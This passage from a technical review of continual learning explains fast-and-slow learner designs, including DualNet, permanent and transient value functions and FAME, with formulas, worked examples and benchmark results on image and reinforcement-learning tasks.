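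The conference version of the paper leaves out the division, so the answer is (2, 2). Both formulas give the same balance between the features, but the overall size scales differently with the multipliers. Multipliers ten times as large would give (0.04, 0.04) under the first formula and (20, 20) under the second.

Because there is a multiplier for every position, the fast learner can strengthen a feature in one part of the image and weaken it in another. Some earlier methods used a single multiplier per feature and chose it by task, so they needed a task label for each image. DualNet computes the multipliers from the image itself. But rescaling cannot add a pattern that the slow learner misses altogether, because a feature with a value of zero stays at zero.

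### A partial separation

When a batch of labelled images arrives, DualNet mixes it with labelled images from the memory and trains on a loss with three parts:

loss = error on new images + average error on memory images + λ × KL divergence from stored outputs

The errors are cross-entropies. For each image, the cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the correct class. It is about 0.11 for a probability of 0.9 and 0.69 for a probability of 0.5. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. At the end of each task, the program stores the network's outputs for the images held in memory. If the outputs for one photograph were 70% wolf, 25% dog and 5% fox, the third part discourages later training from changing those proportions, even if "wolf" would remain the top answer.

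Before making that comparison, DualNet divides the scores behind both sets of outputs by a number called the temperature. This softens the outputs, so the less likely classes count for more. For two classes with scores of 4 and 0, a temperature of 2 lowers the probability of the first from 98% to 88%.

Training uses this loss to update both networks. The gradient, which gives the direction to change each weight to reduce the loss, passes through the fast learner into the slow one. The slow learner therefore trains on labels as well as on its own label-free loss. *Continual Learning, Fast and Slow* (Pham, Liu and Hoi, 2022) explains that this keeps the slow learner's features useful for classification. However, labels from a new task can still disturb these general features.

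Pham and colleagues compare this transfer to the way the hippocampus passes memories to the neocortex. But in CLS theory most of that transfer happens later, through replay, whereas DualNet's two networks change in the same training step. Every image, however easy, also passes through both networks, so DualNet has no counterpart to the choice between quick judgement and deliberation.

### Results on two image streams

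The main test used miniImageNet, a dataset of small photographs with 100 classes and 500 training images per class. Pham and colleagues set aside 15 classes for tuning and divided the other 85 into 17 tasks of five. The programs went through the stream of images once. When a program was told which task each image belonged to, it could keep 50 images per task and chose among five classes, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. When it was not told, it could keep 100 images per class and chose among all the classes seen so far, so by the end guessing would be right about 1% of the time. A second test used CORE50, an object-recognition dataset with 50 classes, divided into ten tasks.

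The competing methods included plain experience replay and DER++, which uses replay but also trains the network to reproduce its past outputs. Another was CTN, an earlier method from the same research group, which adjusts its features to the task and works only when it is given the task's identity. The table compares DualNet with the most accurate competing method in each test, using results from the conference version. Forgetting is the average drop, in percentage points, from a task's best accuracy to its accuracy at the end of training.

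| Test | Method | Final accuracy | Accuracy just after learning each task | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet, task given | CTN | 68.0% | 69.8% | 3.9 |
| | DualNet | 73.2% | 74.1% | 3.9 |
| miniImageNet, task not given | DER++ | 28.3% | 62.7% | 36.7 |
| | DualNet | 36.9% | 63.5% | 28.6 |
| CORE50, task given | CTN | 54.2% | 55.3% | 5.5 |
| | DualNet | 57.6% | 58.9% | 4.4 |
| CORE50, task not given | DER++ | 28.1% | 36.2% | 10.4 |
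| | DualNet | 38.8% | 40.0% | 8.1 |

DualNet had the highest final accuracy every time, but for different reasons. On miniImageNet with the task given, it led because it learned each task better. It forgot as much as CTN, and a version of CTN trained on unaltered images forgot slightly less (3.0 points), which conflicts with Pham and colleagues' general statement that DualNet is more resistant to forgetting.

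When the models were not given the task's identity, DualNet learned new tasks about as well as DER++ and forgot eight points less. Plain replay forgot no more than DualNet but learned much less, reaching only 49.0% accuracy just after each task. DualNet's advantage was combining good learning with comparatively good retention, though its accuracy still fell from 63.5% just after learning to 36.9% at the end.

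DualNet's lead on this test is 12.3 points in the preprint (37.6% against 25.3%) but 8.6 in the conference version, where DualNet's score is slightly lower and its rivals' scores are higher. All the figures are averages over five runs that used the same task order and differed only in their starting weights, so the reported variation doesn't include any effect of task order.

DualNet also trained more than its rivals. Its slow learner took three rounds of self-supervised training between batches of labelled images, which the rivals did not do. DualNet therefore differed from them in at least three ways: a second network, a label-free loss and extra computation. Removing the fast network while keeping both losses lowered the score on miniImageNet by about five points when the model was told the task, so the label-free loss does not account for the whole lead.

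A network of the same design, trained on all the tasks together with up to five passes through the data, reached 78.0%. Pham and colleagues treat this as an upper limit for DualNet, which came within five points of it. The jointly trained network scored 77.6% without the self-supervised loss, so learning without labels added only 0.4 points when all the data was available. Pham and colleagues conclude that learning without labels is most useful when few images from old tasks remain.

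The researchers also let the programs train on each task for up to 20 passes before moving on. With the task given, DualNet's lead over DER++ shrank from about ten points to three (75.2% against 72.0%). They explain that good general features are most valuable when a program has only one chance to learn from each image. That explanation doesn't fit the results with the task not given, where DualNet's lead was 10.8 points, slightly larger than with a single pass.

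### Learning when few images have labels

A slow learner that needs no labels can learn from unlabelled images, which an ordinary classifier can't use. To test this, Pham and colleagues removed most of the labels from miniImageNet and provided the programs with the task each image belonged to. With 10% of the labels, or about 250 labelled images per task, DualNet reached 54.0% accuracy and CTN 49.8%. With 25%, they reached 62.8% and 55.9%. DualNet with a quarter of the labels was almost as accurate as DER++ with all of them (63.5%).

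With 10% of the labels, DualNet's accuracy averaged 50.0% just after it trained on each task and was four points higher at the end of training. Later training had, on balance, improved its performance on earlier tasks. CTN's accuracy also rose, by two points.

This test mainly shows that DualNet can learn from unlabelled images, which the rival programs could not do. The 2022 paper added a better comparison, this time with Cassle, which also uses self-supervised learning. Cassle scored 45.8% with 10% of the labels and 48.3% with 25%, well below DualNet. But Cassle stores no past images, and Pham and colleagues had to adapt it because its designers intended label-free training to come before labelled training.

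### Unrelated tasks and DualNet++

The same paper addresses a weakness in the original design. The slow learner's features come from all the tasks, and the fast learner comes to rely on them even when some are misleading for the current task. DualNet++ uses dropout, which randomly switches off a small share of these features during training, to keep the fast learner from depending too heavily on any of them. Pham and colleagues set dropout to 0.1 for single-pass streams and 0.2 when the program could train on each task repeatedly.

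On the original tests, this made a small difference. Accuracy on miniImageNet rose from 73.2% to 74.2% with the task given and from 36.9% to 37.6% without it. The gain was larger with only 10% of the labels, when DualNet++ scored 58.0%, four points more than DualNet. On a larger test built from ImageNet, with the task not given, both versions scored 14.9% and DER++ scored 13.7%. Pham and colleagues did not repeat that experiment, so a lead of about one point is weak evidence.

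The CTrL benchmark provided a harder test of unrelated tasks. Its streams mix everyday photographs with handwritten digits, textures, clothing and house numbers. In four of the five streams, the last task is a variation of the first. One stream begins with 4,000 training photographs and ends with 400 of the same kind. DualNet reached 71.9% accuracy on that last task and DualNet++ reached 72.8%, compared with 41.8% for a new network trained on the 400 photographs alone. DER++, which uses ordinary replay in a single network, reached 69.9%, so replay accounts for most of the improvement.

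In the reverse stream, which starts with 400 photographs and ends with 4,000, DualNet scored 64.5% on the last task, while a new network scored 65.6%. Starting with few examples and then learning four unrelated tasks had given DualNet no advantage. Pham and colleagues list this among the situations DualNet handles badly.

### Slow in what sense?

Another way to build a slow learner is to derive it from the fast one. For example, a program can keep a running average of the fast learner's weights, so that a brief change in a weight hardly affects the slow copy.

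*Label-Efficient Online Continual Object Detection in Streaming Video*, a 2022 paper, uses the fast learner's weights to update its slow learner. Its main objection to DualNet is that the self-supervised stage needs extra training on large batches and delays the fast learner while new frames arrive. Another objection is that both learners can overfit when they train on the same small memory. This applies to DualNet, even though its slow learner was supposed to avoid the problem. In the 2022 version of DualNet, the slow learner trains on incoming images as well as stored ones.

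CLS-ER, which Elahe Arani, Fahad Sarfraz and Bahram Zonooz introduced in 2022, also relies on a difference in timing. Pham and colleagues describe it as updating its fast learner often and its slow learner less often. They object that both learners still learn only from labels, and they think the slow learner should have a different training signal, not just a slower schedule.

Pham and colleagues compared the methods on CTrL without providing the task identity. The averages across the five streams were 55.4% for plain replay, 57.6% for CLS-ER, 58.4% for DER++, 60.1% for DualNet and 62.0% for DualNet++. DualNet beat CLS-ER on every stream. However, CLS-ER may have been at a disadvantage because it has several settings that need tuning, and its paper gives no guidance on choosing them for new data. Pham and colleagues tried the settings from that paper and reported the best result.

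*Learning Fast and Slow for Online Time Series Forecasting* (2022) applies a similar division beyond images, to predicting the next values in a stream of measurements.

### Slow learners trained in advance

All the networks in the original DualNet experiments started from random weights. Since then, many researchers have used pretrained networks, which have already learned good visual features from a large dataset. They often freeze the pretrained weights and train only a small addition, so new tasks cannot damage the general features.

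The addition can be very simple. In *Episodic looking*, Rawlinson and Kowadlo (2026) cite work from 2022 and 2024 showing that a "nearest class mean" classifier can compete with leading continual-learning methods on some tests. This classifier averages the frozen network's features over each class's examples and assigns a new image to the class with the closest average. Learning about birds doesn't change the average for buses, though some images that the program used to classify correctly may now be closer to the new class's average. RanPAC, from 2023, improved on this by first passing the features through a layer of fixed random weights.

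A second learner can still be useful after pretraining. When Pham and colleagues started DualNet from a network pretrained on ImageNet and let it continue to learn, its average on CTrL rose from 60.1% to 63.3%. DER++ improved less, from 58.4% to 59.6%. But pretraining changes what the slow learner has to do during the stream. In two designs from 2026, the slow learner does not learn once the stream begins.

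#### Episodic looking

As in DualNet, a fast learner in Rawlinson and Kowadlo's design multiplies the features of a ResNet-18. Their fast learner is a reinforcement-learning agent that looks at each image eight times. After each look, it receives the frozen network's features and current answer, then chooses 128 multipliers between 0 and 2 for the next look. Its reward is the increase in the probability of the correct class.

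The test used CIFAR-100, which groups 100 kinds of image into 20 broader classes. The slow learner first trained on two kinds from every class, such as beavers and dolphins from the aquatic mammals. It was then frozen while the fast learner trained to tell two of the broad classes apart, using three new kinds from each class, introduced one at a time.

| Method | Final accuracy | Accuracy just after learning | Forgetting |
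|---|---|---|---|
| Episodic looking | 78.0% | 78.9% | 4.6 |
| Retraining the whole ResNet | 78.4% | 90.0% | 16.0 |
| Nearest class mean | 80.8% | 79.6% | 2.3 |
| SDMLP | 81.3% | 81.9% | 4.0 |

Freezing the slow learner greatly reduced forgetting, but it also limited what the program could learn. Retraining the whole network gave far better accuracy just after the program learned each new kind, but the two approaches ended with almost the same accuracy. Nearest class means and SDMLP, a small network in which only a few units are active at a time, were simpler additions to the frozen network, and both did better than episodic looking.

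In the comparison of aquatic mammals with fish, almost all the forgetting came from confusing sharks with dolphins and whales. The frozen features of these animals are very similar, and the fast learner could not separate the animals well by adjusting those features. Rawlinson and Kowadlo plan to replay the fast learner's memories to the slow one, which would restore the transfer that CLS theory describes.

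#### Continual Field-Adaptive Models

The other design is for robots that must adapt to new conditions without a connection to a data centre. Singh, Pancholi and colleagues (2026), most of them at the company Skylark Labs, describe it in *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI*. The slow part consists of frozen modules for perception, planning and action. The fast part is a store of "capsules", each recording a situation, a movement that worked in it and the position of the object involved. If the robot has learned to grasp a cup and later finds it further away and turned to one side, the system shifts and rotates the stored movement to match.

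The robot saves a new capsule when the frozen model was unsure, the situation was near the limit of what an existing capsule covers, and sensors confirmed that the action succeeded. Saving takes one step and involves no training. Unused capsules fade away and similar ones merge, which keeps the memory at a fixed size.

In a simulation with five successive environments, learning a new environment lowered success in the earlier ones by an average of 0.5 percentage points. The drop was 11.4 points with LoRA, a common method that freezes a model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones. LoRA gained more in the first environment, 16.8 points against 14.2, but its gains shrank as the sequence went on. Freezing the original weights did not prevent this forgetting, presumably because each environment retrained the same added weights.

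The evidence from physical robots is weaker. Singh and colleagues emphasise the rise in success on individual skills, from 74.0% to 87.9%, as the robots collected capsules, but success on whole tasks, averaged over five kinds of robot, rose only from 65.8% to 68.0%. The study measured forgetting only in simulation. The robots can extend only the skills they already have, so one that can grasp cups might learn to grasp a thermos, but an entirely new kind of task would need new demonstrations. The frozen modules do not learn from the capsules, so their perception and planning do not improve with use.

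## Two learners inside a reinforcement-learning agent

The value of a state can change with the task, whereas a photograph of a bus will still show a bus next month. A corridor might have a value of 10 for a delivery robot while the post room is at the far end, and 0 once the post room has moved. No single estimate is right for both tasks. The robot therefore has to trade stability against plasticity even if it stores a separate value for every state, which prevents interference from overlapping patterns.

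Anand and Precup (2023), in *Prediction and Control in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, describe two problems for an ordinary TD learner in this position. If its learning rate shrinks over time, its estimate settles somewhere between the tasks and is wrong for each of them. If the rate stays high, the estimate follows the current task, and the learner loses what it learned about the previous one. A separate value function for each task would avoid both problems, but the agent would have to recognise which task it was doing. Anand and Precup's agent instead adds together two value functions, however many tasks it meets.

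### Permanent and transient values

The agent's estimate for a state *s* is

*V*(*s*) = *P*(*s*) + *T*(*s*)

*P*, the permanent value function, learns slowly and holds what tends to be true across tasks. *T*, the transient value function, learns quickly and holds the correction needed for the current task. David Silver, Richard Sutton and Martin Müller used the same kind of sum in a 2008 Go program, training the transient part on simulated games. Anand and Precup's agent has no model to simulate with, so both parts learn from real experience.

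After each step from *s* to a new state *s*′ with reward *r*, the agent calculates the TD error from the sums and uses it to change only the transient part:

δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

new *T*(*s*) = *T*(*s*) + α × δ

The agent also keeps a list of the states it visits. When the task ends, it goes through the list and moves each permanent value a small part of the way towards the sum:

new *P*(*s*) = *P*(*s*) + β × (*V*(*s*) − *P*(*s*))

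The agent then resets the transient values to zero and clears the list. These rules apply when the agent stores its values in a table. With a neural network, each update changes the weights in proportion to their effect on the output. An agent that has to choose actions follows the same procedure but learns a value for each action in each state, and calculates the TD error using the value of the best action available in the next state.

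Suppose the delivery robot's permanent values are 3 for the corridor and 6 for the lobby, and both transient values are −1, so the sums match its estimates of 2 and 5 in the earlier example. When it moves from the corridor to the lobby for a reward of 1, the TD error is again 3.5. With α = 0.8, the corridor's transient value rises from −1 to 1.8 and the sum rises to 4.8, while the permanent value stays at 3. If the task ended there, a permanent update with β = 0.1 would give 3 + 0.1 × (4.8 − 3) = 3.18, and the robot would start its next task with that estimate. If the reward was a fluke, most of the error disappears with the reset.

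The permanent update applies the same running-average rule to what the agent learned in each task. Knowledge moves to the slow part only after the fast part has learned it, which is closer to CLS theory than DualNet's design is.

### Where each task starts

Anand and Precup prove eight theorems about this design for agents that store values in a table and estimate the value of a fixed policy. According to the first, if an ordinary TD learner starts from the permanent values and has the same experience and learning rate, its estimates will equal *P* + *T* at every step. In the example, an ordinary learner with an estimate of 2 would also have moved to 4.8. So having two learners doesn't make learning any faster within a task, and the benefit comes entirely from the values each task starts with.

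With enough experience of one task, the transient part converges to the difference between the task's true values and the permanent values. The sum of the transient and permanent values is then correct even if the permanent values are poor. In effect, the transient part learns a version of the task in which the reward for each step is *r* + γ*P*(*s*′) − *P*(*s*), the prediction error of the permanent values.

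Two more theorems concern the permanent values. If each task is drawn at random with fixed probabilities, regardless of earlier tasks, and β shrinks at a suitable rate, the permanent values converge to the average of the tasks' true values, weighted by how often each task occurs. This average minimises the expected squared error at the start of a new task.

A state might be worth 10 in one task and 0 in another, with each task equally likely to come next. The permanent estimate is 5, which is off by 5 in either task, so its expected squared error is 25. An ordinary learner that has just mastered the first task has an estimate of 10. Its squared error is 0 if the first task comes next and 100 if the second does, so its expected squared error is 50. An agent that resets its estimate to 0 also has an expected squared error of 50.

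This advantage depends on how often the task repeats. If the same task always returns, the ordinary learner does better, because it starts with no error while the permanent estimate is still moving up from 5. If the task repeats with probability *p*, the ordinary learner's expected starting error is 100 × (1 − *p*), which is lower than the permanent estimate's when *p* is above 0.75. If the tasks always alternate, the ordinary learner starts with an error of 100 every time, four times the permanent estimate's.

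In this example, the permanent part remembers the first task only approximately. Once an ordinary learner has mastered the second task, its estimate of 0 has a squared error of 100 for the first task, compared with 25 for the permanent estimate of 5. Anand and Precup prove a general version of this result, which holds on average after enough experience of the new task. But the permanent estimate is wrong for both tasks, and the agent has to relearn the missing 5 each time the first task comes back. Their last theorem gives a smaller upper bound on the two-part agent's error early in a new task, but does not guarantee a smaller error at every step.

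### Tests with changing rewards

In the simplest experiment, an agent moved at random around a five-by-five grid with a goal in each corner and had to estimate the value of each square. Two of the goals gave a reward, and Anand and Precup changed which two every 50 episodes. They compared the two-part agent with an ordinary TD learner and with one that reset its values at every change, and repeated the test with neural networks and on larger grids.

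The resetting agent did badly because it had to relearn everything. The ordinary learner had large errors just after each change, and its estimates for the other tasks got worse as those for the current task improved. The two-part agent adapted quickly and kept a lower error on the other tasks throughout.

In another experiment, the agent had to choose its actions. Two goals in the upper of two rooms gave rewards of 5 and 0, and the rewards swapped every 500 episodes. Q-learning, the standard method of learning action values by TD, had to undo its old preference after every swap. The two-part agent needed less experience to find a good policy again. Its permanent part averaged the two tasks, so it could not indicate which goal was currently worth 5, but the average still made the upper room worth reaching. Q-learning also starts each task furthest from the right answer when the tasks strictly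 alternate.

In all these tests the agent knew when the task had changed. For agents without that information, Anand and Precup changed the method so that every *k* steps the agent updates its permanent part and multiplies the transient part by a number λ between 0 and 1 instead of resetting it. Setting λ to 0 and *k* to the length of a task gives the original method. They tried many combinations of *k* and λ on a small grid with hidden task changes, and for every *k* they tried, the method did better than Q-learning with at least one λ.

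They then built a neural-network version, PT-DQN, and compared it with the Deep Q-Network (DQN) in two environments with hidden task changes. PT-DQN's two networks were each half the size of the DQN, so both systems had about the same number of parameters. In JellyBeanWorld, an endless grid scattered with coloured items, red items were worth −1 and blue items +2, and these rewards swapped every 150,000 steps. In MinAtar, a collection of simplified Atari games, the task switched at random between three games. PT-DQN collected more reward than every other method tested in both environments, by a large margin in JellyBeanWorld and a smaller one in MinAtar.

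One comparison agent, a DQN with a much larger replay buffer, did worse than the ordinary DQN. Replay protected the image classifiers because old photographs kept their correct labels, but an old record of a red item worth +2 is misleading once red items are worth −1. Another comparison agent had a separate output layer for each task and was given the identity of the current task, but it also did worse than PT-DQN. Anand and Precup explain that its output layers shared earlier layers that kept changing, so an output layer that had been unused for a while no longer fitted the features it received.

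In a further JellyBeanWorld experiment, Anand and Precup doubled the size of both systems, again keeping their totals equal. The larger DQN learned slowly at first but caught up with PT-DQN and was still level with it after 6 million steps. They conclude that the division helps when an agent is small relative to the complexity of its world, and neither helps nor harms when the agent has capacity to spare. They expect real environments to be complex enough for the division to help, but the experiment does not test that.

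### Separate representations

The permanent and transient parts of the 2023 agent received the same features. Anand and Precup (2026) argue in *Permanent and Transient Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* that the two parts need different features. For a driver, the permanent part should represent the city map, and the transient part should represent today's road closure. If both parts can represent the closure, the permanent part will learn some of it and be slightly wrong when the road reopens.

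A test on a chain of 20 states shows the effect. The true values were the sum of a fixed pattern shared by all tasks and a second pattern whose strength changed between tasks. The permanent part converged after a single task when it could represent only the fixed pattern, but when it could represent both, its estimates swung towards each task's values at the end of that task.

In a second test, an agent chose between going left and right along seven states. Its transient part received only a light-intensity feature tied to the location of the reward. This agent readjusted within five episodes of each change, faster than agents that used all the features throughout. In both tests, though, the experimenters decided in advance which features belonged to which part, which an agent in a new environment would have to work out for itself.

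#### The convergence result

When TD learning estimates values from features, its errors can grow instead of shrinking, which is a concern when the two parts use different features. Anand and Precup prove that each part converges to a single solution if the estimates are weighted sums of fixed features, the policy is fixed, the tasks come up independently at random, and β becomes vanishingly small compared with α.

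The proof relies on the permanent part learning much more slowly than the transient part. The permanent values hardly move, so the transient part can settle as if they were constant. The permanent part's updates also have a stable target, because the transient part has in effect always settled. If there is only one task and both parts use the same features, the permanent part ends up with the whole value function and the transient part goes to zero.

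#### A transient memory made of slots

The proof doesn't cover the system that Anand and Precup built for larger problems, which combines a neural network as the permanent part with a table as the transient part. The table stores values for particular observations, so a correction to one has little effect on the rest. It works in four steps:

1. The program turns an observation into a set of tokens, each recording what kind of object is at a particular position.
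2. A method called MinHash turns the set into a short signature. Each MinHash function gives every possible token a random-looking number and keeps the smallest number in the set. The chance that two sets produce the same number equals their overlap, the number of shared tokens divided by the number of distinct tokens in the two sets combined.
3. Parts of the signature select a bin in each of several tables. Each bin has a fixed number of slots. A new observation takes an empty slot or replaces the one that has gone unused longest, and starts with the average of the values already in the bin.
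4. To read a value, the program combines the observation's own slot with the average of the others in the bin, giving them weights of ρ and 1 − ρ, and adds up the results from all the tables.

For example, two views of a 63-square grid that differ in three squares share 60 of 66 tokens, a 91% overlap, so they often produce the same MinHash numbers. If a view's own slot holds 2, its neighbours average 1 and ρ = 0.85, that table contributes 0.85 × 2 + 0.15 × 1 = 1.85. The TD error updates the slots in the same proportions. The table can store a new experience at once, like the hippocampus in CLS theory, but it tends to put similar observations in the same bin, whereas the hippocampus keeps them apart.

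#### Results on images and Craftax

In the first large test, photographs from five categories stood for five states. One of five actions was correct in each state, and the correct action changed every 100,000 steps without warning. The new system recovered quickly after each change. The table alone lacked the capacity to learn the task. The 2023 design, which used neural networks for both parts, never learned a useful policy, and Anand and Precup attribute this to unstable updates. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered earlier, had no effect on an ordinary network's performance.

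The other main test was Craftax-Classic, a survival game with 22 achievements, such as collecting coal and making an iron pickaxe. Harder achievements bring larger rewards. The main comparison was with PQN, a deep Q-learning program that gathers experience from many copies of the game in parallel. With 1,024 copies running, the two-part agent reached a return of 10 in under 50 million steps, half as many as PQN needed. It reached 15 within 150 million steps, while PQN needed more than 200 million.

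However, the two-part agent took twice as long to run as PQN because it stores observations in its table one after another. PQN could complete about 300 million steps in the time the two-part agent takes for 150 million, so PQN would probably reach a return of 15 sooner. The two-part agent compares better when only two copies of the game run at once, a setup that might suit an agent that learns from its own experience. With two copies, it took 16 to 18 hours, compared with 14 to 15 for PQN, and learned successfully while its rivals struggled, though this result comes from only three runs.

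Craftax's rules and rewards also stay the same throughout training. The agent meets new situations as it gets better at the game, but the test measures how quickly it learns one game, not whether it remembers an earlier one. The system has many settings to tune, including the number of tables, the slots per bin, ρ, λ and the transient learning rate.

### FAME

An average is a good starting point when the agent knows nothing about the next task. But an agent can also try out several starting points and see which works best. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, use this approach in FAME, whose name refers to its fast and meta learners. The fast learner trains on the current task. The meta learner is the slow part, a single policy that should work on every task so far. (The name doesn't refer to meta-reinforcement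 learning, which trains a network to learn new tasks quickly.)

#### Measuring task distance and forgetting

Sun and colleagues first define the distance between two tasks as the difference between their optimal value functions or between their optimal policies, measured for example by squared error or KL divergence. Two tasks with different rewards can therefore be close if the same behaviour is best in both. This definition helps explain when old knowledge should be useful, but the agent can't calculate the distance when a task begins because it doesn't yet know the optimal policy. FAME relies on a trial instead.

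Their measure of forgetting compares the policy before and after training on a new task:

forgetting = sum over states of *m*(*s*) × *d*(*s*)

*m*(*s*) is the share of time the agent spent in state *s* under the old policy during the old task, and *d*(*s*) is the difference between the old and new policies in that state. Suppose the delivery robot spent 90% of its time in the corridor and 10% in the lobby under its old policy, and that *d* is 0.1 for the corridor and 2 for the lobby. Forgetting is then 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.29. If the robot never enters the lobby under the new policy, weighting by the new policy's visits would give only 0.1, because it would leave out the lobby, where the robot has forgotten most.

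The same measure could use values instead of policies, but values depend on the scale of the rewards, so a game with scores in the hundreds would dominate one with scores below ten. FAME therefore uses policies even when its fast learner is a DQN, turning the DQN's action values into probabilities that favour actions with higher values.

#### Merging new knowledge

Near the end of each task, FAME saves some of the states the fast learner visited and the actions it took. These records go into a "meta buffer" along with those from earlier tasks. When the task ends, the program trains the meta learner to minimise total forgetting across all the tasks. With KL divergence as the measure of difference, this simplifies considerably. The KL divergence between a task's policy and the meta policy *M* has two terms, and only one of them depends on *M*. Minimising the total is therefore the same as maximising

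sum over tasks of the average of log *M*(*a* | *s*)

where *M*(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the meta learner gives to the saved action *a* in the saved state *s*. The meta learner simply learns to predict what each task's fast learner did, as Expert Iteration's apprentice learned to predict the search's moves. This is ordinary supervised learning, and in the MinAtar tests it took a couple of minutes per task.

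Sun and colleagues present the rule as an update that merges the previous meta learner with the new fast learner, but the simplified form contains neither network. The old knowledge comes from the saved records, so this part of FAME is a form of replay.

A second version, FAME-WD, is for robots, whose actions are continuous, such as how far to move an arm. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to shift to become another. If both policies are normal distributions with independent components, the squared distance is the squared difference between their means plus the squared difference between their standard deviations. FAME-WD trains the new meta policy to stay close to the previous one in states from earlier tasks and to match the fast learner in states from the latest task. It only needs to save the states, because the two policies supply the actions.

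Neither version can resolve a direct conflict between tasks. If one task requires going left in a certain state and another requires going right, and the buffer holds equal numbers of examples from each, the best prediction is 50% for each direction.

#### Choosing a starting point

When a new task begins, FAME briefly tries out three policies: the meta learner, the fast learner from the previous task and a new network with random weights. The trial lasts 600 steps in MinAtar and ten episodes in the robot tests. Formally it is a hypothesis test, in which the agent uses the meta learner only if it can reject the hypothesis that

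value of meta learner ≤ the larger of the other two values

Otherwise it compares the other two. Sun and colleagues write that simply picking the policy with the highest score works well in most cases. They recommend a rigorous test when mistakes would be dangerous, as in driving.

In the robot tests, if the meta learner wins, the fast learner starts with a copy of its weights. This isn't possible in MinAtar because the fast learner needs to output values and the meta learner has learned only to output a policy. There the fast learner starts afresh, but for the first 50,000 of its 500,000 steps its loss includes a penalty for differing from the meta policy. Keeping the penalty for the whole task raised the final score in Space Invaders from 18.7 to 20.0 but lowered it in Breakout from 14.5 to 11.8.

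In MinAtar, the agent chose the meta learner 95.1% of the time when it had encountered the game before. For new games, it more often started from random weights.

### How well FAME learns and remembers

The MinAtar test used ten sequences of seven tasks, and each task was one of three games. The table shows the average score in each game at the end of a sequence. Forward transfer is how much better a method learned new tasks than a network that started from scratch on each task, as a share of the possible improvement. Forgetting is the drop in score after a task ends, scaled to make the games comparable.

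| Method | Breakout | Space Invaders | Freeway | Forward transfer | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting again each time | 6.5 | 3.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 1.31 |
| Continuing with one network | 10.6 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 0.13 | 1.26 |
| Large replay buffer | 10.7 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 0.16 | 1.65 |
| PT-DQN | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.07 | 1.64 |
| FAME | 14.5 | 18.7 | 1.7 | 0.16 | 0.72 |

FAME retained far more of what it had learned than the competing methods did. Its advantage in learning new tasks was smaller, and the large replay buffer produced the same forward transfer as FAME.

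Anand and Precup, who found that PT-DQN outperformed every rival, measured how well it played the current game while it was learning. Sun and colleagues used the same games but measured how well it could play all three at the end, and its scores were near zero. They attribute these scores to PT-DQN's permanent part, which they treat as the counterpart of FAME's meta learner. But the permanent part was designed as a starting point for the transient part to correct, so it need not play well by itself. Sun and colleagues also write that they reset the parameters of every rival to FAME except the continuing network when a new task arrived. If they reset PT-DQN's permanent part, they erased the knowledge the test was meant to measure.

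In full-size Atari games, each task was a different mode of one game, such as Space Invaders with faster bombs or Freeway with heavier traffic. FAME's final normalised score averaged 0.96 across ten modes of Space Invaders and 0.90 across seven modes of Freeway, compared with 0.61 and 0.41 for the best competing methods. Its forward transfer was also high, at 0.63 and 0.68. However, continuing to train a single network gave slightly better forward transfer in Space Invaders, at 0.65, presumably because the modes are so alike that the latest network is nearly always a good starting point. These results average only three runs.

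The robot tests used Meta-World, in which a simulated arm does jobs such as closing a door or pressing a button. Three of the competing methods set weights aside to preserve performance on old tasks. PackNet reserves part of one network for each task, while ProgressiveNet and CompoNet add new parts as tasks arrive. The table gives averages over three sequences of ten tasks.

| Method | Success on all tasks at the end | Forward transfer | Forgetting (points) |
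|---|---|---|---|
| Starting again each time | 9.3% | 0 | 71.0 |
| Continuing with one network | 3.7% | −0.27 | 42.7 |
| PackNet | 49.1% | −0.19 | 0 |
| CompoNet | 61.2% | −0.09 | 0 |
| ProgressiveNet | 61.9% | −0.11 | 0 |
| FAME-KL | 73.3% | 0.02 | 7.3 |
| FAME-WD | 76.7% | 0.00 | 2.3 |

The methods that set weights aside forgot nothing, but they learned new tasks less well than a fresh network did. FAME forgot a little and finished with the highest success rate. But its forward transfer was close to zero, so earlier tasks hardly helped it learn new ones. Trying several starting points mainly protected FAME from bad ones, such as the previous network, which reduced forward transfer by 0.27 when used every time.

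On a harder sequence of ten robot tasks, FAME-KL reached 37.0% and FAME-WD 34.0%, compared with 32.5% for ProgressiveNet. Sun and colleagues ran ProgressiveNet only three times on this sequence, with a standard error of 7.4 points, so either difference could easily be due to chance.

### What each design keeps

| | Permanent and transient values | FAME |
|---|---|---|
| Slow part | Average values across tasks | One policy that imitates what worked in each task |
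| Fast part | A correction to those values | A complete learner for the current task |
| How the agent acts | On the sum of the two parts | With the fast learner during training, and the meta learner when tested on all tasks |
| Stored experience for the slow part | Recent states only, cleared after each update | 1–2% of the data from every task |
| Must be told when the task changes | No, if it updates on a timer | Yes |
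| Must be told which task it is in | No | No |

Anand and Precup's design needs less information and less storage, but its slow part has no old examples to protect it. Only its low learning rate slows its drift towards the current task, and as with the penguins, that is not enough if the task lasts too long. In JellyBeanWorld, PT-DQN updated its permanent part 15 times between changes of task. Suppose the permanent estimate for a state starts at 5, the state is now worth 10 and the transient part has learned the difference. When the task changes, the permanent estimate will be about 9.0 if each update closes a tenth of the gap, and about 5.7 if each closes a hundredth. The right rate therefore depends on how long tasks last, and an agent without task boundaries doesn't have that information.

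FAME replays records from old tasks alongside those from new ones, so it forgets more when it stores fewer records. When Sun and colleagues cut the records saved from each MinAtar task from 12,000 to 4,000, the final Space Invaders score fell from 18.7 to 14.7 and forgetting rose from 0.72 to 0.93.

They describe the buffer as scalable because its size is fixed however many tasks there are, but it never had to discard anything in their tests. Seven MinAtar tasks filled 84,000 of its 100,000 places. The ten Space Invaders modes exactly filled a buffer of 200,000, and ten robot tasks exactly filled one of 100,000. Once a buffer is full, each new task would have to replace records of earlier ones. In the robot tests, the training for each merge also grew in proportion to the number of tasks so far, from 5,000 batches after the first task to 50,000 after the tenth.

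The designs also suit different kinds of change. The MinAtar games look different from one another, so a single policy can use the screen to select which actions to imitate. JellyBeanWorld looks the same before and after its rewards swap, so a meta learner trained on both tasks would learn to approach red and blue items equally often, and the fast learner would have to relearn which colour currently gives a reward.

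## The view that slow learning is what makes fast learning possible

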